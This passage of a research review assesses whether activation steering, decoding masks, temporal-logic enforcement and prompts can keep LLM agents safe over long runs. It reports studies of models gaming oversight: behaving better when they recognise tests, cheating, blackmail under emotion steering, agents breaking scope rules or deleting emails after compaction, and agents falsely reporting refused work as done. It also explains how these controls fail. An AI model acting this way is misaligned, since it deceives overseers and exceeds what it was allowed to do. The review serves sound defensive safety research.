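Training also affects whether models detect steering. Macar and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that this ability first appears when developers train a model on preferences between pairs of answers. In Gemma 3 27B, removing the direction associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Ordinary tests may therefore underestimate what models can detect.

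A model can detect a steering vector without resisting it. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report injected vectors, and the best detected 95.5% of concepts it had not seen in training. They then steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions. All five gave those answers more often than before the detection training, and the rate in Qwen 2.5 32B rose from 21% to 35%. One reason is that the untrained models often became incoherent at high steering strengths, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Rivera and Africa suggest that the signal behind the verbal report does not feed back into the computation in a way that counteracts the vector.

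### The forecast that steering will stop working

The 2026 post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that recovery will become a serious problem as models improve. Steering fails if it is too weak, because the model recovers, or too strong, because the output becomes incoherent. If more capable models can recover from stronger steering, the range of useful strengths will narrow until none is left. The post's particular concern is steering that stops a model from recognising a safety test.

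Its author tested this on Gemma 3 models of several sizes by asking what type of bird a caracara is, which is a falcon. The steering vector was the difference in activations between "owl" and "hawk" in the same sentence. The author increased the steering strength and measured how often answers contained "owl" and how well the models solved five simple Python problems. Smaller models said "owl" while they could still write code, but the largest models became incoherent first. The author asked only the three smaller models about a capital city and a planet. On those questions too, larger models had a narrower range of strengths that produced the wrong answer while they could still write code.

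The post says "soon" because resistance to steering might develop as quickly as models' ability to recognise tests did. The first signs of that ability appeared in March 2024, and by September 2025 it was complicating outside evaluations. The comparison shows that such a change can be fast, but not that resistance to steering is growing.

Commenters objected that the experiment used the simplest kind of vector, and recommended steering more layers and asking more varied questions. One had tested a different method on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters and seen no clear decline with size. The author replied that needing ever better methods is worse than having one that keeps working. The author also conceded that a specific false fact may be unusually hard to induce, and suspected that larger models store facts more redundantly. If so, the experiment is better evidence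 about factual recall than about steering in general.

An older result agrees with the forecast. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and fitted the largest effect y to the size x in billions:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

They suggest that the additional computation in larger models drowns out the vector. But the formula has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only three model sizes. It also predicts a fall from 0.21 to 0.09 between the two smaller models and almost no further decline at 70 billion parameters. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters in 16 settings. Steering worked significantly better on the smaller model in eight settings and on the larger model in two.

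Trends like these can depend on how researchers set the dose. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) first applied vectors at a fixed layer and dose in Qwen3 models, and larger models seemed easier to steer. But the same dose was a different fraction of the residual stream's size in each model. When they scaled the dose to the residual stream and chose the layer separately for each model, the trend from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters was no longer significant. Steering also had a clear effect in five larger models of up to 72 billion parameters.

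Two other studies find that steering generally works at least as well in larger models. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the number of steerable concepts in the Pythia family rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 at 6.9 billion, but did not increase after 2.8 billion. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering vectors changed which tool a model chose in 81% to 100% of cases for instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters, and in 27% to 92% for smaller ones.

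These results are compatible with the owl experiment. Wu and colleagues measured changes on neutral prompts, where nothing opposed the vector, while the vector in the post opposed a fact the model had learned. Larger models might be as easy to steer as small ones on neutral prompts but harder to steer against facts they have learned.

Steering does work against opposition in some large models. Llama-3.3-70B recovered most often from irrelevant vectors, yet Herbster and colleagues used steering to keep it honest and compassionate under system prompts that demanded the opposite. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports that emotion vectors changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated or resorted to blackmail. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a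 model to behave differently in tests and then used steering to restore its ordinary behaviour, which is close to the use predicted to fail in the post.

Even where steering works, it may be no better than prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) finds that current vector methods balanced effect and side effects no better than prompting did on either of two models. The forecast that simple vectors will become harder to use therefore seems plausible for steering against well-established facts, but the evidence does not support a general decline in their usefulness as models get larger.

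### What recovery could mean for an agent

The recovery experiments cover single answers and mostly use vectors unrelated to the task, so any conclusion about agents is an inference. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether models would recover from steering that matters for safety. Steering towards honesty usually produces text that fits the conversation, so it may not trigger a restart.

The risk is probably greatest when the vector gets in the way of the task. Suppose an operator uses a vector to enforce the folder rule, but the bug is in a shared library outside the folder. After several failed fixes, the agent might write that its approach is wrong and edit the library. For the operator, the safety control has failed, although the agent has done much the same as a model that returns to a question about closets. A system prompt telling the agent to notice when it is stuck and get back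 on track could make this failure more likely, since a similar instruction quadrupled recoveries in Llama-3.3-70B.

Conditional steering might not prevent this, because the agent could reach the edit through reasoning that never crosses the threshold. An evaluation could give the steered agent tasks that it can solve only by breaking the rule, and record the step at which the agent first argues for breaking it. Running the same tasks without written reasoning would show whether that reasoning helps the agent overcome the steering.

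## Constraints on decoding

Decoding constraints apply as an agent generates each token of a tool call, so they still act when its reasoning has overcome a steering vector. Hard constraints set the probability of forbidden tokens to zero, while soft constraints make some tokens more or less likely. A strong soft constraint can look the same as a hard one in a single reply, but the two differ over a long trajectory because the context can change the model's token scores by more than any fixed adjustment.

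### Why a hard mask works at any length

Before the model samples a token, the software works out the set A of tokens that could still lead to a permitted output, given the text so far. Operators usually define permitted outputs with a grammar, a set of rules for building valid strings, or with a schema, which lists the fields of a tool call and the values each can take. In *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), the mask adds 0 to the score of every token in A and minus infinity to every other score. If p(v) is the model's own probability for token v, the new probability is

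q(v) = p(v) / Σ_(w in A) p(w) for v in A, and q(v) = 0 otherwise

A valid output is possible at the start, and at each step the mask removes every token that would make one impossible, so any output that finishes is valid. This guarantee does not depend on the length of the context, the system prompt or the model's preferences, so it holds at step 10,000 as it does at step 1. However, the grammar must express the right rule, and a token limit can still cut an output off before it is complete.

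Masks can also add little overhead. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports speeds close to unconstrained generation for Java, Go, Python and JSON. However, *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports substantial overhead and, in some small models, worse task performance.

### What a valid tool call can still do

Suppose the coding agent has traced the failing test to a file in the folder "packages", but the operator has masked the path field so that every path must begin with "payments". The model has written "pa" and now gives 99.9% probability to "ckages" and 0.1% to "yments". The mask removes "ckages", so "yments" goes from 0.1% to 100%. The call obeys the folder rule, but the agent is about to edit a file it would almost never have chosen. If two permitted tokens had split the 0.1% into 0.06% and 0.04%, their probabilities would have become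 60% and 40%.

Recording the total probability of the permitted tokens before masking would therefore be useful. When that total is tiny, the model was about to break the rule, and the scaffold could return an error message instead of forcing an edit to an arbitrary file.

A mask also does not make the model choose well among valid options. In *Brief Is Better* (2026), the software forced models to name one of the available functions. This stopped them from inventing functions, but when they did not reason first, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose a wrong function in 24.5% of cases and the 7-billion-parameter model in 9.5%.

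The mask sometimes removes the correct output. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that if tool names are the only permitted outputs, the model cannot decline to call a tool. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) suggests that a schema for the agent's final answer can also prevent tool calls, by making the tokens that start them unreachable.

A well-formed tool call can still do damage. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied an agent that served simulated airline customers under a written policy. When the agent ran on GPT-4o mini, 78% of its failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool returning an error. For example, the agent might cancel a booking against the policy, using a call that a schema would accept.

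A mask does not control what happens after the call either. An agent that can edit only the payments folder could write a script there that changes other folders when the tests run, which is one reason operators also use sandboxes.

### How masking distorts whole outputs

The example of "pa" and "yments" illustrates a general problem that Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) described in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, and it wrote one about 90% of the time. When they applied a grammar mask that allowed only 00000 and the 16 five-digit strings that start with 1, only 30% of outputs ended in 1.

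The model began its output with 0 or 1 about equally often. After a 0, the only valid output was 00000, so the mask forced the model to write it, even though the model gave that string almost no probability. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses the same grammar with a model that assigns equal probability to all 17 strings. The string 00000 should then appear in 1 of every 17 outputs, but under the mask it appears in half of them.

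To keep the model's relative preferences among whole valid outputs, the software would have to weight each token by what is likely to follow it:

Q(v | text so far) ∝ p(v | text so far) · c(text so far, v)

Here c is the probability that the model, without a mask, would go on to produce a valid output. An ordinary mask treats c as 1 whenever it is above zero. In the folder example, c after "pa" was at most 0.001. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that the same distortion affects systems that speed up generation by having a small model draft tokens for a larger one to check.

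Computing c exactly is usually intractable. Park and colleagues propose ASAp, which starts with ordinary masking and lowers its estimate of c wherever earlier samples encountered forbidden continuations. The estimates eventually converge to the right values, but this can be slow. They tested ASAp on Mistral-7B with 2,000 samples per problem. On one programming problem, it produced 1,588 correct samples, compared with 12 for ordinary masking. On another, where ASAp had not converged, it produced 69 correct samples, compared with 363 for masking.

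An agent can't draw 2,000 samples before every tool call, and its context is different each time. *Stateful CARS* (2026) reduces this problem by sharing what it learns about invalid actions between histories that leave the same future actions valid. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model to fit the grammar, which changes the weights and so is not inference-time steering. This training raised scores by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks.

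On a long task, distortion in one call can also affect later calls, because the forced text stays in the context. If the context shows that the agent edited a file in the payments folder, the agent may treat the edit as part of its plan.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

A grammar for a single call cannot express "no payment before approval", because the rule forbids a payment at step 5 but permits the same payment at step 6 if approval arrives in between. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a harmful sequence can consist entirely of calls that look ordinary individually.

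Rules of this kind are usually written in temporal logic, which describes sequences of events. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access), meaning that at every step, an agent that has not authenticated does not access data. The payment rule has the same form:

G(¬approved ⇒ ¬pay)

To enforce a rule that payments need approval, the software has to track whether approval has arrived. A state machine can do this. It starts in the state "no approval". When the approval tool confirms, for example, a payment of 400 euros to a particular supplier, the machine moves to "approved" and saves the amount and the supplier. A payment can go ahead only in that state and only if both details match. The machine then returns to "no approval".

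The scaffold stores this state outside the context, so it survives compaction and isn't diluted as the context grows. *Trident* (2026) uses such machines with saved values. *Sapien* (2026) applies the same idea to the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". The agent must first list the transactions, and can then send money only to a listed sender and only in a listed amount.

The software can enforce the rule by masking tokens while the model writes the call, or by checking the finished call before the tool runs. Checking the finished call works with commercial models that do not expose their full token probabilities, though it is not strictly a decoding constraint.

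*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Agent-C, which records every tool call and result and uses a logic solver to check whether the next call would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C has open models rewrite the offending part of the call and asks closed models for a new call. Qwen3-8B succeeded on 42% of retail tasks when it rewrote part of the call, compared with 37% when it was asked for a new one.

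*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) checks finished tool calls against a graph of the messages, tool results and approvals that could have influenced them. One test used a team of agents that answer questions about drug safety and need a supervisor's approval before consulting official drug labels. Reddy and colleagues use four short programs that compare a call with the airline's database.

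| Study and agent | Tasks | Rule violations, without → with enforcement | Task success, without → with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | Retail service | 62% → 0% of tasks | 26% → 53% |
| Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline service | 30% → 0% of tasks | 42% → 44% |
| Kamath and colleagues, GPT-5 | Airline service | 29% → 0% of tasks | 38% → 43% |
| Palumbo and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Drug safety | 40 → 0 unapproved lookups in 15 runs | 15 → 15 of 15 runs |
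| Palumbo and colleagues, average of three models | Airline service | No overall rate given | 75% → 82% |
| Reddy and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | Airline service | No overall rate given | 30% → 42% |
| Reddy and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Airline service | No overall rate given | 61% → 72% |

The design guarantees the zeros, provided the rules are correct and the software monitors every relevant action. The task success rates are more informative. They rise partly because a forbidden change to the database often makes the task fail, and Kamath and colleagues count a task as successful only if the agent also followed the policy.

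Enforcement can also keep agents from completing ordinary tasks. In tests with malicious instructions hidden in tool results, one of the policies that Palumbo and colleagues enforced cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

Each rule also needs separate testing. When Reddy and colleagues compared blocked calls with the correct solutions, their cancellation rule was right in all 161 cases, but their baggage rule was right in only 2 of 42.

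### When masking does worse than an explanation

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, combine hard and soft constraints. Their software translates a written manual into temporal logic and works out which tools are unsafe at each point and which would make progress. While the model writes a tool call, the software sets the probability of unsafe names to zero. It also raises the probability of a token v that belongs to a useful call, before rescaling:

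p′(v) = p(v) + η · b

The constant η sets the strength of the push. The counter b starts at 1 and increases at each step where the agent delays the call, so the push grows during the run until the agent makes the call. Most soft constraints keep the same strength throughout.

The software also checks the finished call, because the mask restricts each argument separately and two permitted values can form a forbidden combination.

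The researchers counted a task as successful only if the agent completed it in all five runs. In four domains, masking raised Llama 3.1's success rate from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%. But in a set of banking tasks, written feedback about blocked calls raised it from 0% to 76% when used alone and only to 43% when combined with masking. Feedback alone also outperformed the combination for the other three models on those tasks. This may be because the mask pushed the models into calls they would not otherwise have written, while feedback let them reconsider.

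The outcome also depends on what the agent does after a refusal. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested seven models on procedures that required 2 to 50 tool calls. Blocking a call with a warning improved compliance in five of them, although the software let the call through if the agent repeated it. Ending the run after repeated violations was the worst setting for four models. In one airline task, GPT-4o mini repeatedly triggered the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

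Refusing individual calls can't enforce some rules. Elkoussy and Perez give the example of a rule that every opened file must eventually be closed. The agent could always close the file later, so no single call breaks the rule. Anand and colleagues instead prevent the agent from finishing while it still has duties to complete, up to a limit on the number of calls. This keeps the agent from stopping early but doesn't make it complete those duties.

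### Enforcement over 44 turns

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) reports one of the longer tests, in which an agent managed a ten-step purchasing project over a 44-turn conversation. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned finished ones again. The agent succeeded only if it carried out every requested step exactly once and did nothing that was blocked or cancelled. Each figure for Qwen3-235B covers 128 conversations.

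| What the agent received | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist every turn | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction every turn, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% |
| The instruction, with software that refused wrong actions | 98% | 95% |

Without reasoning, the agent often repeated a finished step even when the checklist marked it as done. Reasoning closed much of the gap, and the difference between the last two rows was no longer statistically significant.

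Enforcement depends on the stored state being correct. When the researchers inserted errors into it, success fell from 98% to 72% with an average of 0.8 errors per conversation, and to 6% with an average of 6.5. If a state machine persists beyond the context, so do its errors, and a false "approved" recorded at step 10 could still permit a payment at step 200.

Enforcement also depends on software that correctly matches the user's requests to steps. This component made no mistakes until a second model reworded the requests. It then got about 2.4% of turns wrong, or roughly one turn per conversation, and success with enforcement fell from 100% to 78%.

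Refusals can also go unnoticed. In 70 of 86 cases where the software refused an action by the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, the agent replied as if the work was complete. Telling the agent about the refusal in the same turn eliminated these false reports.

### How context can outweigh a logit bias

The simplest soft constraint is a logit bias, a fixed number added to a token's score. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, and the unwanted one leads by L. With a bias b, its probability is

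1 / (1 + e^(−(L + b)))

| Lead of the unwanted token | Bias | Probability of the unwanted token |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 95% |
| 3 | −5 | 12% |
| 9 | −5 | 98% |

At first, the bias cuts the unwanted token's probability from 95% to 12%. If later context raises the token's lead to 9, perhaps because a tool's output repeats it many times, the probability rises to 98% despite the bias. Bringing it back to 12% would take a bias of −11.

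A larger bias still leaves some risk on a long run. With a lead of 3 and a bias of −10, the probability of choosing the unwanted token is 0.09%, but over 200 independent choices the chance of it appearing at least once is about 17%. A hard mask would reduce that chance to zero. The bias also applies only to the penalized token, so the model can express the same thing in other words.

### Guided and contrastive decoding

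Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference that a prompt makes to the model's predictions. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) adapted the method from image generators to language models, and *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) applied it to system prompts. For a prompt c and a strength γ, the formula is

log p̂(v) = log p(v) + γ · (log p(v | c) − log p(v))

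Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary generation with the prompt, while γ = 3 triples the difference. Exaggerating the difference can also favour tokens that are unlikely even with the prompt, so *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* adds a threshold that excludes them.

The formula suggests that guidance should weaken as the prompt's influence fades, although this is inferred, not measured. If the prompt raises a token's log probability by 2, guidance with γ = 3 adds another 4. If the prompt's effect shrinks to 0.2, guidance adds only 0.4. To add 4 again, γ would have to rise to 21, which would also magnify any irrelevant differences between the two runs. Guidance faded in Li and colleagues' eight-round conversations, which fits this inference.

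A small difference can be harmless. If the model's own earlier replies already keep it writing in French, it needs little further guidance. But the folder rule leaves few traces in the context, so a small difference there would mean that the prompt has lost its effect while the agent still needs it.

Contrastive decoding usually compares a stronger model p with a weaker model q. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (2026) gives the resulting probability as

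π(v) ∝ p(v)^(1+α) · q(v)^(−α)

This is the guidance formula with γ = 1 + α, with the stronger model replacing the prompted run and the weaker model replacing the unprompted run. The contrast doesn't depend on a prompt, so it won't necessarily fade as a prompt's effect does, but it could change if a long context affects the two models differently.

Measurements over long outputs are scarce. *Beyond Logits* (2026) studied models that describe images and measured how much probability contrastive decoding moved to different tokens at each step, compared with ordinary decoding. With a standard method, the median was 72%, a large change at most steps. When the researchers added their own attention-based method, the figure stayed between 10% and 20% throughout the output. With this addition, the size of the intervention was steady within single outputs, but this does not show that its effect on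 an agent's behaviour would stay steady over many turns.

The missing measurement would be easy to collect for guidance, because the software already computes the probabilities with and without the prompt. A scaffold could record the difference at every step of a long run, which would show whether it shrinks.

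## Whether these controls can be relied on for safety

A control bears safety weight if the argument that a system is safe would fail without it. Suppose a company argues that its coding agent cannot damage the customer database because a sandbox blocks all access to it. The sandbox bears safety weight. The company may also tell the agent in its system prompt to leave the database alone, which saves time on blocked calls, but this instruction bears no safety weight because the sandbox would block access anyway. If the company removes the sandbox, the safety argument depends entirely on the instruction.

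Most experiments on prompts and steering vectors measure how much a control lowers the average rate of bad behaviour. Cutting that rate from 10% to 1% is useful when each failure does little harm, as with a badly formatted report. When a single failure is serious, the control has to keep failures rare over whole trajectories, including on untested tasks.

### How small risks add up over a run

If an agent complies with a rule at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance that all n steps comply is

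p^n

| Compliance per step | Clean runs of 200 steps | Clean runs of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 98% | 90% |

Even without drift, the agent could break the rule only about once in 20,000 steps for 99% of 200-step runs to finish without a violation.

Drift makes short tests misleading. Suppose the risk of failure per step rises evenly from 0.1% at step 1 to 1.9% at step 200, an average of 1%. About 13% of full runs would finish without a failure. An evaluator who tested only the first 20 steps would measure an average risk of about 0.19% per step and, assuming it stayed constant, would predict that 69% of full runs would finish without a failure. Most multi-turn tests of steering vectors covered 20 turns or fewer.

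Correlated failures are concentrated in fewer runs. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of failing in 10% of runs, and the other 90% of runs never fail. The average risk per step is again 1%, but 90% of runs are clean and each bad run contains about 20 violations. An agent that copies its own earlier violations would produce a similar pattern. If something in the task causes the failures, such as a comment planted in shared code, every copy of the agent that reads it could fail at once.

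Correlated failures also weaken the case for combining controls. Two controls that each miss 1% of violations together miss 0.01% if their failures are independent, but up to 1% if the same event defeats both. A system prompt and a reminder are both text in the same context, so one forged message that cancels the rule might defeat both.

### What a clean test record can show

An evaluator who runs n trajectories without a failure cannot conclude that the failure rate is zero. The 95% upper limit is the rate p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

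(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean trajectories, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%, so a company that ran the agent on 10,000 tasks could not rule out 100 failures. Lowering this limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean trajectories. One failure among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

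The evaluator has to count trajectories rather than steps, because the steps of one trajectory share a context and so are not independent tests. If each of the 300 trajectories had 200 steps, treating all 60,000 clean steps as independent would give a misleadingly low figure of 3/60,000, or 0.005%.

Few steering experiments include anywhere near 300 trajectories. Herbster and colleagues ran 40 ten-turn dialogues, and even if none had failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%.

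The rule of three also assumes that future tasks resemble the tested ones. In the recreated inbox experiment, all 100 sessions were clean before compaction, which would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3%. After compaction, the agent deleted emails in 30 of them.

This assumption can fail if a model recognises that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when a line at the top of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line hardly changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the findings as very tentative, and they come from a single environment. Still, an evaluator whose tests were all recognisable as tests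 would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating rate in unlabelled runs about fivefold.

### Side effects of steering

A vector that reduces one kind of failure can cause another, and any assessment of safety has to include both. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured these effects across 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They built a vector for each behaviour and kept the 47 to 52 per model that reliably changed their target behaviour. They applied each of these vectors at five doses to 96 prompts, and a judge model rated every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

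Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of usable doses, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. Some vectors had far fewer side effects than others. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9.

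Vectors tended to make replies either more elaborate or more terse, and this accounted for about 64% of the variance in side effects. In an agent, more elaborate messages would presumably fill the context sooner and so trigger compaction more often, but the experiment tested only single replies.

Ong and colleagues also show that a common safety check does not work. Engineers sometimes assume that a new steering vector is harmless if it has low similarity to the refusal direction. In these models, low similarity did not mean that refusal would stay the same. No similarity score could predict all the side effects, because the score for behaviors A and B is the same in either order, while steering toward A can affect B differently than steering toward B affects A. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both were significant. For instance, steering Gemma-3-4B to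 be thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough.

Their own forecasting method estimates how a steering vector will change the activations a few layers later, using only text from the unsteered model. For the side effects it predicted to be largest, it was right 68% to 78% of the time about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time. An engineer could use the method to choose what to test first, but it is wrong too often to replace the tests.

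Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked at safety behaviours in particular. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to reduce bias, invented facts or refusals, and scored the models on 18 datasets. They summarise side effects as the root mean square of the changes on all the datasets that a vector was not meant to affect:

entanglement = √( Σ (steered score − unsteered score)² / number of datasets )

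The changes are squared, so accidental improvements count as much as harm, and a high value shows that a method is unpredictable but not necessarily dangerous. The individual results are more worrying. Scores on social behaviours such as sycophancy fell by up to 76%, and suppressing refusals lowered scores on everyday moral judgements by up to 26%. Depending on the model, vectors meant to reduce invented facts also shifted political answers by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left. These are the worst cases, but they occurred after the standard procedure had excluded settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much.

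### Steering as a tool for audits

Laboratories also use steering in safety audits, where it does not have to work for hundreds of steps. An audit means little if the model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested, a recognition researchers call evaluation awareness. To check for this, auditors find the direction in the activations that represents being tested, suppress it while the model works through the same scenarios, and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports that the model behaved slightly worse with evaluation awareness suppressed. The card for Claude Opus 4.7, published soon afterwards, reports that the same intervention increased deception more than it had in earlier models.

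Anthropic's newer models are more aware of being tested. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. In September, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Its analysis of the model's internals reads activations instead of steering them, using a tool that translates them into text. In one scenario spanning many simulated months, the model responded well to a user who had become dependent on it. Nobody in the conversation had mentioned graders, but the tool's translations repeatedly described the scenario as a graded exercise.

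Reading activations can show that a model is treating a situation as a test, but not how it would behave if it did not. According to a November post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's judge model linked evaluation awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts from Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Steering is one of the few methods that could estimate this effect.

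This supports the view that steering belongs in audits and research, where its weaknesses are easier to manage. Auditors can repeat a run at several doses, compare it with random vectors, discard incoherent output and check their findings by other means. The AuditBench benchmark contains models trained to conceal a particular behaviour. When Herbster and colleagues gave an investigator agent their honesty steering as a tool, it discovered about 80% to 90% of the hidden behaviours, compared with about 40% for the honesty steering in the original benchmark.

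Even if steering is used only in audits, safety can still depend on it. If a company releases a model because it behaved well while a vector suppressed its evaluation awareness, the safety argument depends on that suppression having worked. The vector might have removed only part of the model's awareness, in which case the good behaviour is weak evidence. Bad behaviour is also ambiguous, because side effects of the vector could have caused it. But auditors can investigate a specific incident further, so steered audits are better for finding problems than for ruling them out.

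### Steering in a deployed model

In June 2026, Anthropic briefly planned to use steering vectors in a product. The original system card for Claude Fable 5, quoted by Willison (2026), describes safeguards against helping to develop competing frontier models, for example by designing training infrastructure. The safeguards would make the model less effective without users being told, through methods such as changing the user's prompt, adding steering vectors or applying a small amount of fine-tuning.

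Anthropic reversed the plan within 48 hours after a strong negative reaction, as thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. When a classifier flags such a request, the system now visibly switches the user to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 notes that the earlier version described an initial form of these safeguards.

The objection was to hiding the intervention, so the reversal is not evidence that steering vectors work badly. The original plan also doesn't show that Anthropic trusted them to keep an agent safe. They were meant to make certain answers less useful, and other methods were available for the same job. If they had failed, someone would have received better help than Anthropic intended, so the plan required much less reliability than stopping an agent from deleting a database would.

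### Steering as a permanent safety net

The most ambitious proposal is to leave steering on all the time. Herbster and colleagues suggest that their conditional methods could serve as a lightweight safeguard, because they don't intervene on tokens where the model is already behaving well. Input filters look for malicious requests, so they can miss a model that starts to deceive unprompted. A steering vector acts on the model's internal state, so in principle it can correct dishonesty whatever the cause.

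There is good evidence that a steering vector taken from a model still works after fine-tuning has made that model less honest. Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, which is known to make models misbehave on unrelated tasks too. Its honesty score on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with a vector taken from the original model raised the score to 79.4% under target projection and 74.6% under mirror projection. The operator would therefore not need to know that the model had become less honest, or to rebuild the vector afterwards.

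These average improvements are large, but many failures remain. In the original Llama, target projection raised the MASK score to 81.2%, so the steered model was still dishonest on nearly one prompt in five. If an agent faced ten such situations in a run, and the outcomes were independent, it would stay honest in all ten only about 12% of the time. Ordinary tasks put less pressure on a model to lie than MASK does, but a safety control matters most when that pressure is high.

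A vector applied permanently would also have side effects throughout the trajectory. Conditional steering limits them only if the threshold separates harmful from harmless text, which it failed to do for honesty in Llama. As with capping, the vector also has to match the failure it is meant to prevent. Herbster and colleagues acknowledge that a single direction may not be enough for some threats, and that companies cannot apply the method to models they access only through an external service.

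A conditional steering vector could still be a useful additional safeguard against a trait such as dishonesty for a company with access to the model's weights. Before relying on it for safety, the company would need to test it in hundreds of full-length runs with its own tools, at a steering strength chosen for the agent rather than for chat.

### Whether prompts and reminders are enough

A company could also decide that capable models need only clear instructions, repeated when necessary. This is the cheapest approach, works with any model and does not involve editing activations. Evidence from long tasks also supports it. GPT-5.1 resisted pressure to abandon its goal and recovered from another model's mistakes. Restoring the exact text of company rules after compaction ended violations in all seven models Chen tested. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than its previous models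 to ignore explicit constraints, and that safety instructions in the system prompt made it handle harmful requests better in single replies and longer conversations.

The trend towards better compliance may not continue, however. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was due to run ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex the following month. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on keeping to its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

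These reports give no failure rates or task lengths, so they are not evidence that the model's instructions faded. They do show that a leading laboratory's decision to release a model can still depend on whether the model stays within an authorised task, and that a newer model can be worse at this. A company that relies on prompts alone would have to repeat its tests with every new version.

Greater obedience to prompts also has a drawback. Mythos 5.1 scored lower on MASK than other recent Claude models because it was more likely to follow system-prompt instructions to make false statements, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its reasoning, it identified the claims as false but treated them as low in harm. It was also somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept unverifiable claims that it had authorisation.

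### Enforcement outside the model

The remaining option is to rely for safety on software that the model does not control, such as permissions, sandboxes and required approvals. If the coding agent's operating-system account cannot write outside the payments folder, that restriction holds even if the agent forgets the rule, overcomes a steering vector or acts on a forged message. The risk no longer compounds with each step in the same way, because the software applies the same check at step 200 as at step 1. Engineers can also inspect and test the software without interpreting a neural network.

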